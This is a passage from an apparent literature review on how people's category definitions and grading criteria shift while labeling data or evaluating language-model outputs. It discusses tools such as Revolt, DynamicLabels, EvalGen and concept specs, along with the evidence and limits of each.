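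In experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but it cost more than traditional crowd labeling. Chang and colleagues also tried a version in which workers did not collaborate, and it was less accurate and more expensive. They argue that the groups make up for the initial cost because a requester can reuse them when she changes her mind. Suppose, using invented prices, that traditional labeling costs $100 and Revolt costs $250. A requester who buys new traditional labels each time she changes her definition spends $200 in total if she changes it once, which is less than Revolt costs, and $300 if she changes it twice, which is more. Revolt therefore suits requesters who expect to revise their category several times, or who want to train several classifiers with slightly different boundaries.

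### Editing the definition instead of the labels

Simard and colleagues cite the 2014 paper and treat concept evolution as one of several problems neglected in machine learning research, which focuses on improving the learning algorithm. They propose a separate discipline, machine teaching, for making the person who teaches the algorithm more productive.

Their description of a typical company project shows why a change of mind wastes so much work. Someone writes labeling guidelines and sends out perhaps 50,000 examples for labeling. When the labels come back, she may discover that the guidelines were wrong and have to start again. If the problem only shows up when the model performs badly on test traffic, the cycle has typically taken weeks.

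Simard and colleagues want to borrow a solution from programming. Dozens of software engineers told them they were confident they could write the game Tetris in a month. A handful of machine learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a computer to recognize kitchen utensils in the same time. Simard and colleagues think the engineers were more confident because programmers know how to break a problem into parts that they can build and test separately.

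A labeler can define gardening as a list of sub-concepts. To exclude botanical gardens, the labeler removes that item from the list, and the pages keep their more specific labels.

This position paper offers anecdotes instead of an experiment. Splitting a concept helps only if its parts have clearer boundaries than the whole, but sub-concepts can evolve too. A labeler who has decided that botanical gardens don't fit the concept may still change her mind about whether a castle with a rose garden is a botanical garden.

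Felix, Dasgupta and Bertini also cite the 2014 paper in *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018), but they criticize its tool. They argue that a person who can only label pages or groups of pages can't easily tell what the model has learned from them. In their system, the user describes each label with a list of words, optionally combined with "and", "or" and "not", and the software finds the matching documents. They claim that adding or removing a word is easier than moving whole sets of documents.

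They tried this with Agari, a security company that had over 60,000 emails from the mailboxes of a network of scammers. Agari had identified three types of scam and supplied six to twelve keywords for each. Some keywords were too general. "Wonderful" was meant to find romance scams, but it also matched rental scams that mentioned wonderful houses. The team removed such words and added exceptions, such as excluding emails containing "rental application" from romance scams.

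They ended up with 12 types of scam. One of the new types covered only 0.32% of the relevant documents, but the investigators valued it because it was a new kind of scam. Someone who labeled a small random sample could easily have missed it. When the team checked samples by hand, on average, 94% of the documents under each label belonged there. The figures for rental and romance scams were only 77% and 79%, because the two share so many words. A labeler can tell them apart by reading the emails, so some distinctions are easier to make with examples than with keywords.

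### Changing the list of categories

Felix and colleagues also ran a study that shows how much people's ideas can change. Nine people had an hour to create a menu of business types from 19,348 online reviews, after first guessing which labels they would find. Six later said their final labels were different or very different from what they had expected, and only one said they were similar. They chose the categories themselves, so their ideas had more room to change than those of someone who only has to decide what counts as gardening.

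On average, the participants found 81% of the nine business types in the data. Some spent so long refining the words for their first few labels that they ran out of time to look for others. Felix and colleagues had expected people's word lists to be much easier to understand than lists from a standard topic-finding algorithm, but they were about equally clear. When other people matched the lists to business types, their agreement scores were 0.74 and 0.72. The study didn't include structured labeling, so it doesn't show whether editing words is easier than moving groups.

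In *DynamicLabels*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) cite Revolt but not the 2014 paper. They point out that Revolt's experiments covered only yes/no categories, and they study sets of several labels. In interviews, eight machine learning practitioners said they draft some labels, try them on more data, find problems and revise, which is much like concept evolution.

DynamicLabels brings a crowd into this process. The practitioner drafts a set of labels from 50 images. Each crowd worker looks at 30 images and invents labels for them before using the practitioner's. The software then shows which labels the workers confused, suggests replacements from the workers' own labels, and previews the effect of each change.

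Sixteen practitioners used DynamicLabels for one set of images and a simpler display of the crowd's votes for another. One learned that workers had put yoga fliers under "nature", and rewrote the description to specify plants and forests. Practitioners split or merged labels in 12 of 16 sessions with DynamicLabels and in 6 of 16 with the simpler display. Thirteen of the 16 said DynamicLabels supported their decisions better. It also took longer to use, especially for event fliers, which took an average of 32.4 minutes, compared with 17.4 with the simpler display.

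Park and colleagues didn't test the quality of the revised labels, so it is unclear whether the revisions improved them. Ten of the practitioners tried to reduce the number of conflicts that the software reported, but fewer conflicts doesn't necessarily mean better labels. For example, merging "city" and "countryside" removes every conflict between them, but it also removes a distinction that the model may need.

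### When people grade a language model

Developers often use one language model to grade the outputs of another, and a person has to check the grader. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called EvalGen, which proposes grading criteria and several tests for each, each one either a short program or a prompt for a language model. The person grades some outputs, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those grades.

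Shankar and colleagues found that users don't fully know from the start what they want: "users need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps users define criteria". They call this criteria drift. It is very close to concept evolution, except that users assign grades instead of category labels.

They add that some criteria seem to depend on which outputs a person has seen. For example, someone grading a chatbot's gardening advice may not think to penalize recommending plants that are poisonous to dogs until she sees an answer that does it. After the developers update the chatbot, it may make new kinds of mistakes, and she will need new criteria for those. By contrast, someone labeling a fixed collection of web pages can hope to see every kind of page eventually.

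*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that asked subject experts to write criteria for an educational chatbot. The experts then compared the chatbot's answers with a language model's ratings of them. When they disagreed with the ratings, they tried to clarify the wording of the criteria, adjust the scales and add guidance. Some of these changes probably better expressed what the experts had always meant. But an expert can also end the disagreement by choosing a criterion that is easier for the model to apply, even if it is further from what she wanted.

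People's criteria don't always improve as they change. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people judging chatbot answers mostly took them literally in the first round. In the second, they paid more attention to references, but tended to trust answers that had many of them without considering whether the sources were genuine or relevant. They had become more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate.

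Drift also makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers rated ideas in two waves, and an AI system used the first ratings to guide its later ideas. Higher scores in the second wave could mean that the ideas had improved or that the raters had become more generous, so the study included the same control ideas in both waves. One of its corrections subtracts the change in each person's rating of a control idea from that person's later ratings of the AI's ideas.

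For example, suppose someone's average rating for the AI's ideas rises from 5.0 to 6.0, while her rating for the control idea rises from 4.0 to 4.8. Subtracting the control's 0.8-point rise leaves an improvement of only 0.2. This correction works if she has become equally more generous to all ideas. It can fail if she has started to care more about originality, because an unoriginal control idea might then lose points while an original AI idea gains them.

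*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on criteria drift with Attune, a tool that helps people develop scoring rules from examples. It starts from the premise that, besides finding criteria in individual outputs, a scorer has to know what outputs scored 4 have in common and how they differ from those scored 3. The rules together must also cover every output. A labeler similarly compares two groups of pages, but she can leave a difficult page under "could be", while a complete scoring system has to give even a difficult output a number.

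### Should the definition come first?

The tools described so far let a definition emerge as people look at examples. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't cite the 2014 paper, calls for an explicit definition before measurement begins. It warns against asking crowd workers to label by their own unstated understanding and then treating a classifier trained on those labels as the definition. If a company says its chatbot produces little hateful text, outsiders need to know what the company counted as hateful before they can dispute the claim.

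Agarwal and colleagues proposed a format called a "concept spec", which consists of patterns with slots, such as text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* toward it. The spec lists and defines the possible values for each slot, such as religion for the target group and slurs for the hate expression. They had a language model write specs for hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, either directly or through a longer process with a literature review and a simulated panel of experts. They also converted a published definition of each concept into a spec.

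For each concept, one expert spent about 15 hours scoring the three specs. Four of the six specs scored 1 out of 5 for clarity, including the published definition of hate-based rhetoric. The AI-written specs were often inconsistent. One listed migration status as a possible value for the target group but left it out of the definition of "target group". Some definitions were also circular, such as one that defined race/ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. The two experts were co-authors, so these scores are better evidence of particular faults than of which method is best.

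The specs also divided up the same concept in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues applied each spec to the same texts and measured how well the labels from one predicted the labels from another, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). The scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for digital empathy. Writing a definition first therefore makes a choice explicit, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right one. The study didn't test whether people label more consistently with a spec.

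Shankar and colleagues' findings are a problem for anyone who expects a first definition to be final, but Agarwal and colleagues present their specs as starting points for people to refine. EvalGen also ends with explicit criteria. The disagreement is over whether to trust the written definition or a person's judgment of an example when the two conflict. Changing the definition makes sense when a labeler is working out what she wants, but changing it halfway through a company's comparison of this year's chatbot with last year's would spoil the comparison.

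If the definition does change, some of the old labels will be wrong. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026), which doesn't cite the 2014 paper either, describes a way to find them when the definition is an explicit rule. Suppose the rule says that a page is about gardening if it gives growing advice or belongs to a public garden, and the labeler deletes the second condition. Only pages from public gardens can be affected. If three of her 20 botanical garden pages explain how to grow orchids, they still meet the first condition and keep their labels. The software changes the other 17 to "no". With structured labeling, she would have had to find the three orchid pages and separate them herself.

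Lamaakal's software does this by comparing the old and new rules and checking which parts of the old rule each label depended on. It keeps the labels that can't have changed, recalculates others where it can, and refers the rest to a person. In tests on financial, demographic, security and network data, it processed 14.7% of the records and found 94.6% of the records that needed a new label. An average update took 179 seconds, compared with 993 seconds for relabeling everything and retraining the model.

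Lamaakal reports that choosing the same number of records at random found 71.1% of the affected ones, which is puzzling because a random 14.7% of all records should contain only about 14.7% of them. The random sample may have come from a smaller pool, in which case the advantage over it is hard to interpret. The savings shrink when a new rule affects most of the data. Many labelers have no rule that software could run, and for them a group with a clear tag is a rough substitute.

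Other researchers doubt that every difference between labels needs fixing. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a kind of measurement, like a survey. In their basic model, a label is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ,

where *μ*ⱼ is the true label of item *j*, *β*ⱼ is error from the item's difficulty, *ρ*ᵢ is the lasting tendency of labeler *i*, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ is noise on a particular occasion *t*, for example because she is tired. An extended version allows the true label to differ from person to person, as it might for hate speech. Chew and colleagues tested their approach on a dataset in which several people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for every source of variation in their model. They also provide a test of whether a task behaves as if everyone shares one truth. If it does, combining people's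 labels makes sense. If it doesn't, a developer may do better to model individual labelers or the whole spread of answers.

This approach is useful for disagreements between people, but it fits concept evolution less well. In the basic model, the true label *μ*ⱼ doesn't depend on the occasion *t*, so if a labeler accepts botanical gardens in March and rejects them in April, the model treats the change as error. Keeping both sets of labels wouldn't help her either, because a classifier trained on both might give the next botanical garden a 50% chance of being about gardening. That would be a fair description of a divided public, but not of a labeler who has decided to reject botanical gardens.
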